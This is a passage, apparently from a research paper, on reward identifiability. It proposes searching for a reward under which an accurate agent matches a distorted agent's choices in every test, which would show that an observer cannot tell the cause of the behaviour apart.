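Finding a counterexample would be much stronger evidence. For each distorted agent, a second team could search for a reward that makes an accurate agent behave the same way in every test the observer may run. The search should cover only rewards that the observer can't rule out beforehand, such as those that depend only on the payment. If the team finds an exact match, the observer can't identify the cause with those tests, however much data they collect. A near match means the observer would need many more choices to tell the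 two agents apart.

If the observer can see the learning history, the search would have to match the agents' choices throughout learning as well as at the end. It would also have to use the same reward in every environment, since the equivalent-reward formula already guarantees a match when each environment can have its own reward. If the search fails, a match may still exist among rewards it didn't try.
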